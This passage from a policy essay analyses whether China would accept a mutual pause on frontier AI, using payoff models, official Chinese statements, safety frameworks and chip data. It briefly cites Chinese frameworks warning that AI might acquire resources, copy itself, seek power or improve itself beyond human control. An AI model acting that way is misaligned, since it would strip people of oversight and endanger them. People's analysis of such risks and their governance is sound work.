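Each country's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the value of what it would have if it survived, minus what it spent. If one country breaks out and its rival waits, the first gets all of the control and the rival gets none. If both pause or both race, each gets its share. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, but the country's spending is still subtracted.

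In Gan's example, Y is 1, Z is 4 and each country's share is one half. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Cooperation is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 difference, and lower spending accounts for the other 0.6.

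Gan chose these inputs rather than estimating them, and says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Gan also assumes the prisoner's dilemma ranking from the start, so the paper can't be evidence that China ranks the outcomes that way. The formulas are more useful for working out what a government would have to believe to rank the outcomes differently.

The ranking can also change in favour of restraint. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those of a much more dangerous scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting rather than race in response to a rival's breakout. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves.

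### A pause that freezes second place

Gan assumes that a mutual pause would leave each country with the same share of control as a race would. A country that is behind might doubt this. If a pause stops China while it is behind, and the American advantage lasts, China may end up with a smaller share than it thinks it could have won by competing. The formulas can account for this lock-in by giving China different shares in a pause and a race.

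The variation below replaces some of Gan's inputs with others that are equally hypothetical. China is assumed to expect 50% of the control in a race but only 30% after a pause. The risks are also much lower, with a 2% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 3% if one advances and 5% if both do. Everything else is unchanged.

| Risks | China's share in a pause | China's share in a race | Both pause | Both race | China prefers |
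|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Pause |
| Gan's | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.0 | Pause |
| Low | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.05 | Race |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.74 | 2.05 | Pause |

With Gan's risks, China prefers the pause despite losing two-fifths of its share, because a race would so often end in catastrophe. With low risks and equal shares, it also prefers the pause, because racing costs more. Deadlock in this example requires both low perceived danger and lock-in.

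Other inputs could also lead China to race. Severe lock-in would be enough by itself, since even with Gan's risks China would choose to race if a pause left it with less than about 8% of the control. Low danger is never enough by itself in these formulas, because a race always costs more than a pause and is never safer.

A small concession would also break the deadlock in the table. If the terms of the pause left China with a share of 0.33 instead of 0.3, its payoff would rise to 2.07 and it would prefer to pause. The United States would still do much better than in a race. In refusing the original terms, China would therefore be bargaining for better ones, even though it really did prefer racing to the pause on offer.

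In Gan's formulas, racing is wasteful, as war is in Fearon's example, so some division of control always leaves both countries better off than racing would. But such a division may be hard to deliver. The United States could hand over chips immediately, but several successive presidents would have to keep a promise to share the benefits of AI for decades.

### The follower's dilemma

People who agree that China is behind disagree about whether it would want a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, includes the argument that the Chinese are "losing the race, so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours". A pause would stop the leader from pulling further away, but it would also stop the follower from catching up, so a government that expected to overtake its rival might oppose one.

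Both arguments can be sound because they rest on different forecasts. A follower gains from a pause if it expects to fall further behind in a race, but a pause locks it into second place if it expects to narrow the gap. The formulas depend on how China's share of control after a pause compares with its share after a race, and China's being behind today doesn't determine either share.

Suppose again that a pause would leave China with 0.3 of the control. With the low risks, China would prefer to race only if it expected to win at least 0.48. With Gan's risks, the threshold is about 0.83, so China would have to be confident of winning most of the control. If it expected no more than 0.3 from a race, it would prefer the pause in either case.

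By the same arithmetic, the American refusal is harder to explain than the Chinese one. If a pause left the United States with the other 0.7 of the control, then under the low risks it would prefer to race only if it expected to win about 0.89. With Gan's risks it would never prefer to race, because even total control would be worth only 2.2 to it, while the pause would be worth 3.22. An administration that refuses must be more optimistic about winning, less worried about catastrophe or more concerned with something the formulas leave out. If both governments preferred to race under the low risks, at least one would be overestimating its chances, because China would have to expect a share of at least 0.48 and the United States at least 0.89, which add up to well over one.

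*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that followers are more reluctant to pause than leaders. In its model, each country either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A pause does not end the contest, and the leader is still more likely to win. The leader therefore has little reason to compromise on safety, while the follower may see recklessness as its only chance of winning.

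Their formulas imply that the leader is much more willing to pause than the follower. Suppose the winner takes all, both countries are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, and the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both behave alike. The leader will then join a mutual pause however mild a catastrophe would be, but the follower will join only if it thinks catastrophe would be at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the countries are level, the figure is 1.6 for both. If the loser could keep 30% of the value of winning, the follower's figure would fall to about 2.3, so an American promise to share the benefits might do more to persuade China than another warning about danger.

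A follower's prospects in a race also depend on where its progress comes from. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Such a country can stay close to a racing leader but is unlikely to pass it. If China resembles this follower, it has less to lose from a pause than if most of its progress comes from its own research.

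What China would gain or lose also depends on the terms of the pause. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that a halt to training would let China catch up in chips unless it also covered chip factories and chipmaking research. That would give Beijing a reason to accept and Washington a reason to refuse. A pause that kept American export controls in place would reverse those incentives. Chinese negotiators could sensibly sign the first kind of pause and reject the second.

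### Growth, weapons and political control

Gan's formulas count development as a cost and leave out the peaceful benefits of more capable AI, which could be very large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts on what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they make anyone richer.

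A further variation, again not Gan's, shows how valuable growth would have to be to make a race preferable. Suppose that racing gives each country an extra benefit, which it enjoys only if it avoids catastrophe, and that both countries have equal shares of control. With Gan's risks, the benefit would have to be more than 2.5 times the value that Gan assigns to survival apart from control. With the low risks, about 0.73 times that value would be enough. This kind of deadlock would be much harder to resolve by bargaining than lock-in, because no division of control could make both countries better off than they would be in a race.

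During a pause, however, China's factories, hospitals and offices could keep learning to use existing models, so China would give up only the growth that more capable models would have added in that time. A government that expected most of its gains to come from spreading today's technology would lose little by agreeing to a pause.

Military uses increase the value of control. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making possible a missile defence with no gaps. Katzke and Futerman argue that China might therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. If the value of control doubles from 4 to 8 in the low-risk example with lock-in, the advantage of racing over pausing grows from about 0.09 to 0.82. With Gan's risks, pausing still scores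 higher, by 2.86 to 2.2.

Fear of an American breakthrough could therefore push Beijing away from pausing alone but toward a reliable mutual pause, which is more valuable to a country that doubts it can win. The fear may also be exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues note Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts' view that espionage would make any lead short-lived.

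The fear of losing control of AI has a more consistent effect, but it does not guarantee restraint. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead despite the danger to humanity. A Chinese government with the same beliefs about America would do the same. A mutual pause would change China's decision if it reduced the chance of an American breakthrough to well below 10%.

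China's incentive to pause depends on how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear uncontrolled AI, but most of their evidence comes from Western scientists, American opinion polls and British and American policy. We can infer little from it about the probabilities Chinese leaders would use in Gan's formulas.

The Communist Party also has its own survival to consider. If AI helped it monitor citizens, manage the economy and respond to discontent, it would have more to lose from a pause. But Katzke and Futerman argue that even a superintelligence under human control could upset the political order of the country that built it, because the few people controlling it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else. They are mainly worried about American democracy, but a ruling party that allows no rival centre of power would have at least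 as much reason to worry about a company or military unit with such a system.

### Payoffs inside the Chinese state

The analysis so far treats China as a single player with one ranking of outcomes. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since there are also many smaller contests within the competing countries.

An ambitious company may prefer to race even if a pause would be better for the country, because its shareholders would collect much of the reward for success while everyone would suffer in a catastrophe. Companies may also disagree among themselves, since the firm with China's best model might like a freeze that its domestic rivals would hate. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a moratorium by citing a plan from Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to invest more than $53 billion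 in pursuing superintelligence. The plan is stronger evidence of what Alibaba wants than of how the party leadership would respond to a good offer from Washington.

Ministries probably differ too. A ministry with industrial growth targets would first notice the growth lost to a pause, while one responsible for public security might notice the dangers of uncontrolled systems. Party leaders can overrule both, but they depend on them for information, and officials who want a programme to continue have a motive to play down its risks. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, China's leaders may not yet have decided how much they would lose from a pause.

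Roussel and colleagues use an American example to illustrate divided interests. A party that faces a presidential election every four years may reject a policy that would benefit the country over decades, because the downsides would arrive before the vote. If an analyst in Beijing took a White House refusal to pause as proof that the United States as a whole would lose from a pause, they would be making the same mistake as an American who treated Alibaba's plans as China's.

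## What Chinese officials, experts and engineers say

Many of the Chinese remarks that Americans quote as proof that China won't pause AI development are poor evidence of what agreement Beijing would sign, as is an investment plan from Alibaba. The speakers range from the president to engineers posting on social media, and they object to different things. Someone's attack on an American executive's plan for slowing AI doesn't necessarily show what they would think of a treaty.

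### Who speaks for China

The table ranks Chinese speakers by how far their words commit the government, starting with those who commit it most.

| Speaker | What the words can show | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and party documents | The line that officials are expected to follow | Usually too general to settle what China would sign |
| Ministries and regulators | The government's agreed position that day | Spokespeople can't reveal a fallback |
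| State-linked institutes | Ideas that officials may be considering | The government can disown them |
| State media | Arguments that the authorities are happy to see in print | They are written to persuade |
| Academics and government advisers | The advice that leaders may be hearing | Leaders can ignore it |
| Company staff | What companies expect to gain or lose | They don't make policy |

Xi's words commit China more than anyone else's because the officials below him build their plans around what he says and seldom contradict it in public. They are still less binding than a signed agreement.

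Speakers with more authority also tend to be less specific. Xi speaks in principles so general that they are consistent with almost any treaty or with having no treaty, while some of the bluntest objections to a pause come from engineers who won't be involved in negotiating one. An analyst who collects only blunt statements will mostly be quoting people who can't speak for the government.

### The question that Guo Jiakun answered

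The nearest thing to an official refusal is Guo Jiakun's answer at the foreign ministry on 14 September 2026. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, gives the exact question. The Reuters reporter said that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and that Amodei had argued that a Chinese advantage would put American national security at risk, then asked whether the ministry had any comment.

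Guo replied that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of governing AI well, which served nobody's interest. He did not mention a pause or a slowdown, or say what China would do if the United States stopped.

The reporter had asked about two subjects in one question, and Guo's complaint about confrontation fits the remark about China better than it fits the slowdown. The Chinese wording is more ambiguous than the English. The ministry's translators wrote "fear-mongering", but Xinhua's Chinese-language report has Guo objecting to people who spread various "threat narratives". An English reader could take "fear-mongering" as scorn for anyone who worries about AI. The Chinese phrase could also refer to talk of China as a threat,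 which the ministry has long complained about. Xinhua's headline writer, however, took Guo to mean narratives about the threat from AI.

Bloomberg followed up the next day, asking the ministry to clarify its response to the calls for a slowdown and to explain how it assessed the risks, including the use of AI to make biological weapons. The question arrived after the press conference, so officials had a chance to draft a plain refusal if they wanted one. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, they answered that the speed of AI made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". They added that China gave equal emphasis to development and security and had just released a new safety framework. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)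 also reports Guo as saying that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

The ministry rejected the American description of China as a threat and endorsed risk management, but it took no position on a mutual pause. Headlines about Beijing rejecting a slowdown capture the tone of the ministry's first answer, but they present a complaint as a decision.

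These answers are weak evidence of whether a refusal would be firm, because a government could have approved the same text whether it was determined to race or hoping for a good offer.

In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged countries not to form exclusive groups or impose ideological restrictions in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. She too objected to restrictions on who can take part, and did not mention the speed of development.

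### Objections in the state press

Amodei had paired his proposed slowdown with tighter controls on chips for China. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, quotes him as believing that his measures against China would slow its progress enough to widen the American lead considerably over three to five years. Chinese editors therefore didn't have to guess at his motive for that part of the plan.

Global Times, a state-run tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It also argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would make a loss of control more likely, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China Daily, another state newspaper, said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" and compared the three American executives to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

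Both newspapers rejected American terms, above all a plan that treated China as a target. Taken literally, their complaint would be resolved if China helped write the rules. But an editorial writer can safely ask to join negotiations that don't exist, so the complaint is weak evidence that China would accept a fair pause.

Later that week, Global Times published interviews with Chinese analysts. Ma Jihua, who studies the telecoms industry, predicted that "No company will actually slow down" and said American firms wanted others to stop while they kept going. Bessent's argument relies on the same fear of cheating, but by China. Inspections might address that fear.

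The same article quoted Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who both opposed falling behind China. Its experts concluded that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to stop both wanted to contain China. If slowing down and carrying on are both proof of containment, nothing Washington does about the speed of AI could count against the theory. Some Americans reason about Beijing in the same way, taking a refusal to talk at face value but treating an agreement to talk as stalling.

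The newspaper supported its case with figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. It attributed American companies' nervousness to this small gap. But the figure also weakens one Chinese argument against a pause. If China is that close, a freeze would leave it almost level, so it would lose much only if it expected to overtake the United States.

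### Engineers who are trying to catch up

People who build Chinese models make the lock-in objection most clearly. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote on X on 11 September that people who already have resources can withstand a pause, but those still building their careers cannot. He argued that slowing down is a precaution for market leaders, while a general pause could close the frontier to rising companies before they can compete. He posted the day before Amodei published his essay, so he can't have been reacting to its chip controls.

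Two others were angrier that Americans were making the rules. Lin Junyang, a former lead researcher on Qwen, complained that Americans told him to slow down just as his side was trying to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why Americans always got to define the game and then change it. Exame reported all three reactions.

Of the Chinese statements from that week, Zhang's comes closest to rejecting any mutual pause, because a general pause would cover American companies too. But like Alibaba's investment plan, it isn't a statement about China's national interest, since a small laboratory in California could make the same complaint about Google.

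It also depends on how the pause treats companies that are behind. If each company had to stop at its current level, they would stay behind. But a pause could instead set one ceiling for everyone, at the level of the most capable existing model, and Chinese companies could keep training until they reached it. That would answer much of Zhang's objection, but American companies would have to wait while their rivals caught up, and Washington might well refuse.

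### Advisers who want narrower limits

In December 2026, senior Chinese experts discussed the American proposals at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, quotes scientists and policy scholars, though it calls them "leaders". Gao Wen was probably the most senior in government terms. He directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy.

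"Development is paramount," Gao said. He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry, but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. So he was rejecting a general slowdown, and perhaps a unilateral one in particular, since the panel objected to China slowing its own industry without good reason. On the most dangerous systems, his position is close to that of Americans who want a conditional pause.

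The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, pointed out that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A rule against dangerous systems would then have to stop some training before anyone knew whether the result would be dangerous. For the companies affected, that would amount to a pause, though Gao might dislike the word, so the two positions are even closer than they seemed.

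Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with constant innovation, and called for compulsory reporting of incidents. Because he wanted evidence to set the pace, a serious accident could change his mind, though the government might not follow him.

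### Why Beijing suspects a trap

Jake Sullivan, who dealt with Chinese leaders as Biden's national security adviser, has said that Beijing sees proposed limits on AI as a trap. He was describing other people's motives, and the Biden administration's chip controls had given Chinese leaders reason for suspicion. If he is right, China was rejecting limits because Americans had designed them, or because it doubted that Americans would keep to them. It might accept limits that bound both countries equally and that it could verify. But a government that simply preferred to race would also have reason to call proposed limits a trap.

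The two governments' accounts of their Geneva talks in May 2024 fit Sullivan's description. The White House said that the American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said that its delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government announced a proposal to slow development, so the talks don't show that China turned down a pause.

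ETV Bharat's *Beijing Hits Back At Anthropic CEO's Call To Curb China's AI Development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, as asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants help with the safety of frontier AI while also restricting China's access to compute. She thinks both countries want to make sure the other can't control a technology they depend on. A pause that left the chip controls in place would not address China's worry about this.

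### Warnings from the top

Chinese leaders have been warning about AI since well before September 2026. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the party's top leadership, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that a driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control. In this comparison, good brakes allow the driver to go fast, so Ding was endorsing risk management rather than a slowdown.

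Xi said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch closely for risks within the technology and from its use, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He made the same point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen four months later, which suggests that it is a settled position.

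Safety was only one of four themes in Xi's Shanghai speech, according to the foreign ministry's summary in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*. The others were openness and innovation, exchange between civilisations and better global governance. Xi's warning was real, but he also offered to spread AI more widely, promising developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. The day before the speech, representatives of 29 countries had signed an agreement to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. At a summit in New Delhi in September, on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

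In these accounts, Xi endorsed human control but said nothing about a pause. A leader worried about control might favour a pause, or might prefer better engineering and stricter supervision while development continues. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers have generally taken the second view and treat AI as powerful but governable. Brian Tse, who founded the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to describe and rank them.

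### Three safety frameworks

China's regulators have been more specific than Xi. On 14 September 2026, within a few hours of Guo's first answer, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published its third AI safety framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that the committee worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and that research institutes and companies helped draft the framework.

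Each edition has said more about losing control of AI. The 2024 edition does not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition adds the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website connected that principle to human survival.

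The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make themselves or their successors more capable. It says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress, and that people should watch for the possibility that the pace and direction of that progress will move beyond human foresight and control. The American employees who signed the open letter on pacing have a very similar worry.

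But the preface calls for attention and vigilance, not a slower pace. The committee says that development and security deserve equal weight, and in the same sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority". Chinese researchers don't seem to have read the warning as an instruction to stop. The week before, according to Exame, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab and engineers from ByteDance submitted a paper setting out five stages toward AI that can improve its own code.

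The frameworks are still better evidence of official concern than a speech at an international conference. Regulators began writing about loss of control two years before Bessent and Amodei used it in an argument about China, and they wrote for Chinese companies as well as for foreigners. In the payoff examples above, China preferred to race when it saw little danger and expected a pause to lock it into second place. The frameworks make it harder to believe that nobody in Beijing sees much danger, but they don't show the estimate that would matter, which is how likely officials think a catastrophe is.

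Some official warnings concern American AI more than AI in general. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security in all areas. Such fears could make a mutual pause more attractive or a race more urgent, and Chen's call is consistent with either.

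The Chinese proposal closest to a mutual pause comes from Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to Chen's ministry. Liu has proposed common terms for when training should be slowed or halted, which treats a halt as something countries could define together. None of the officials quoted above has done this in public. CICIR's link to the security ministry makes it more likely that officials knew about the idea, and perhaps wanted to see how foreigners would react, but it doesn't make the idea government policy. Governments find institutes like CICIR useful partly because they can drop a scholar's proposal without embarrassment.

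### An offer that nobody has made

There is no public record of the American government offering a mutual pause, so neither Guo nor the engineers were replying to one. The closest thing to an offer was Amodei's essay.

Amodei runs a company and can't commit the United States to anything. On the weekend of his essay, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI, wins". If Guo had announced on the Monday that China accepted, China would have been agreeing to a plan the American president had just dismissed.

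China hasn't publicly offered one either. Its officials prefer to talk about the United Nations and the new organisation in Shanghai, which are places to negotiate rather than terms Washington could accept or reject. A real offer would have to specify which training must stop, for how long, who would check, and what would happen to American chip controls in the meantime. Liu's proposal would help with the first of these.

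Diplomats may have tested terms in private, as governments often do before risking a public rejection. The cables that Yardley's bureau read in 1921 show how much a private position can differ from the public one. But anyone who cites a private refusal by China should be able to say who made the offer and what it contained.

### What censorship and diplomacy hide

The Chinese authorities control what people publish, so agreement among Chinese sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Global Times ended its article of interviews with experts by repeating Guo's answer almost word for word, so the ministry, the newspaper and its experts don't count as three independent refusals.

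Censorship also keeps some views from reaching outsiders. An engineer at Alibaba who sympathised with the 1,300 employees who signed the open letter would have good reason to keep quiet, because speaking up would mean siding with American companies in a dispute that state newspapers describe as a cold war. Zhang and Lin ran much less risk by posting the opposite view. They wrote on X, which China blocks, so their audience was largely foreign. Their posts may be sincere but unrepresentative of their colleagues' views.

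The same doubts apply to statements that sound encouraging. China wants other countries, especially poorer ones, to see it as a responsible power and to join institutions that it leads. Xi's warnings about human control help with that and commit him to almost nothing, because no inspector will enforce them. Officials might also stress safety to justify closer supervision of domestic companies. Americans who discount Guo's complaints as propaganda should be similarly skeptical of Xi's reassurances. Advocates of a pause who quote Xi should also consider what Gao Wen has said.

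American statements need the same sorting by authority. Trump can commit his administration, Bessent can speak for it, and Johnson can speak for part of Congress. Amodei and Altman, like Gao Wen, cannot sign a treaty. Because Americans disagree in public, a reader in Beijing might see three famous executives and more than a thousand employees asking for restraint and conclude that Washington is closer to a pause than it is. An American reading the Chinese press, where hardly anyone asks for a pause, could conclude that Beijing is further from one than it is.

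## What China's spending, chips and regulation show

Press statements are easy to make, so they need checking against what China does with its money, chips and companies. Three accounts each fit part of its conduct. China may be racing to build superintelligence before the United States does. It may instead mainly want to adopt AI in factories, hospitals and offices, following the frontier closely enough to copy what works. Or it may be hedging, by keeping its best laboratories near the frontier so that it can race later if it decides to.

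Beijing's aims affect how it would receive an offer of a mutual pause. A government interested mainly in adopting AI would lose little by accepting, while one racing to develop more advanced AI would lose more. A government that is hedging has not yet chosen between these aims, and a serious offer might force it to choose.

| | Racing | Adoption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Goes to a few enormous training runs | Goes to many ordinary uses | Goes to both, with neither at full stretch |
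| Foreign chips | Buys all it can on almost any terms | Buys when the price and terms suit | Buys some while building its own |
| Best models | Keeps them secret | Publishes or sells them widely | Publishes them but can stop |
| Rules | Spare the leading laboratories | Cover products and users | Could extend to training |

Few facts count against the view that China is hedging, because a hedging country would do a bit of everything. Most of the evidence can only help to show whether China is racing or focusing on adoption.

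### Money and computing power

American private investment in AI is roughly 23 times China's and the gap is widening, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which draws on Stanford's AI Index. A country racing for superintelligence would not normally let its rival outspend it by that much. But the comparison leaves out public money. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) lists subsidies, state-backed financing, government purchasing and research grants among the ways Beijing steers a technology it considers strategic. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), four experts' account of the July conference in Shanghai, reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. The investment gap is therefore only weak evidence that China is not racing.

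Computing power is easier to compare, because analysts can count the same chips in both countries. The research group Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Their share had fallen over time, according to the group's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Epoch AI found from the same data that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

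The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, so Epoch estimated those separately in *Geopolitics of AI*. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. That study added up the supply of chips. A companion piece from ChinaTalk worked from demand and reached almost the same total, but it notes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

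Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a very wide range and concludes that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the true figure. The world total comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The only figure here for Chinese production is an investor's estimate from Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, and it deserves less trust than the others.

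| What the figure covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World total, January 2026 | More than 15 million |
| China's total, implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | About 2 million |
| China's total, ChinaTalk | About 2.8 million |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 |
| Compute that Chinese companies could be renting from cloud providers | 670,000 to 9 million |
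| Chinese AI chip output in 2026 | Probably under 300,000 |

The last row treats each of the 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei-class chips in Wing VC's estimate as weaker than an H100, based on what a Chinese practitioner told Graylin. On these figures, a year of domestic production adds less than half as much compute as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Even the higher estimate of China's total compute is less than a fifth of the world's.

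The US restricts which chips China can buy, so China's small stock doesn't show a lack of ambition. Chip smuggling suggests that some Chinese buyers badly wanted more. This is only slight evidence that China is racing, because a company that runs chatbots for ordinary customers needs chips too.

The chips China could have bought but didn't are more informative. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the full allowance came to about 750,000 H100-equivalents, at least two and a half times China's likely output for the year. Nvidia had delivered none by 25 May. Trump said that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University partly blamed American conditions. The US government would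 take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering.

A government racing to build superintelligence would probably have accepted those terms, but one preparing for a long contest might not have, because relying on American chips would give Washington leverage over it. China's reluctance is moderate evidence that it was not racing to win in the next year or two, but weak evidence about the 2030s.

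Chinese designs made up more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, measured by number of chips rather than computing power. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 of them into a single system, at considerable expense. Leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. A hedging government would build an independent chip industry while renting the best American hardware, but so might a government that cared only about adoption, if it thought Washington could cut off supplies at any moment.

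### What the lag figures measure

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from almost nothing to more than a year. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates compare different things.

The 2.7% gap that Global Times cited comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) gives the underlying scores, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points in March 2026. The 2.7% figure is close to meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in answering everyday questions, but it doesn't show which model could work alone for a day on a hard problem.

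Other estimates put the gap in months. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It is a fair guide to what China has published, but it misses any better models that Chinese companies have not released. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months is for cyber tasks, where a model may have to complete many steps without a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". Trump gave no method for his September estimate of a year or more. He may have meant chips, unreleased models or American AI as a whole, and he had a political reason to choose a large number.

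A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose the leader improves by 10 points a year on some test and its rival is five points behind, a lag of six months. If the leader speeds up to 20 points a year and the rival keeps pace, the gap is still five points, but the lag falls to three months.

These figures do little to distinguish between the three accounts. A country that was racing but short of chips might be a few months behind, and so might one that was content to follow. The figures matter more for lock-in, which would harm China less if the gap were smaller. Each government also has a reason to quote the figure that suits its bargaining position.

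### Borrowed progress

China's small lag may also depend on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. In a spring 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, American officials threatened an investigation and sanctions.

China's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) called the charges baseless. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The short interval is relevant because a laboratory can't learn from a model it has no access to. But a laboratory can distil an earlier American model while building its own, so the short interval doesn't disprove the charges.

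If distillation explains much of China's progress, an American pause would slow China as well, because Chinese laboratories would soon run out of better models to learn from. Bessent would then be exaggerating when he describes China advancing while the United States stands still. If Chinese laboratories rely mainly on their own research, as the ministry says, they could keep advancing during a pause. Officials who claim both that China's progress comes from copying and that China would race ahead during an American pause need to explain where the new progress would come from.

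### What the state wants AI for

China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is ambitious but does not require superintelligence. Wang reports that in 2025 Xi called for the country to mobilise its resources to speed up the use of AI throughout the economy. Both goals fit a strategy of widespread adoption better than a race to superintelligence, though official plans often include whatever officials think their superiors want to hear.

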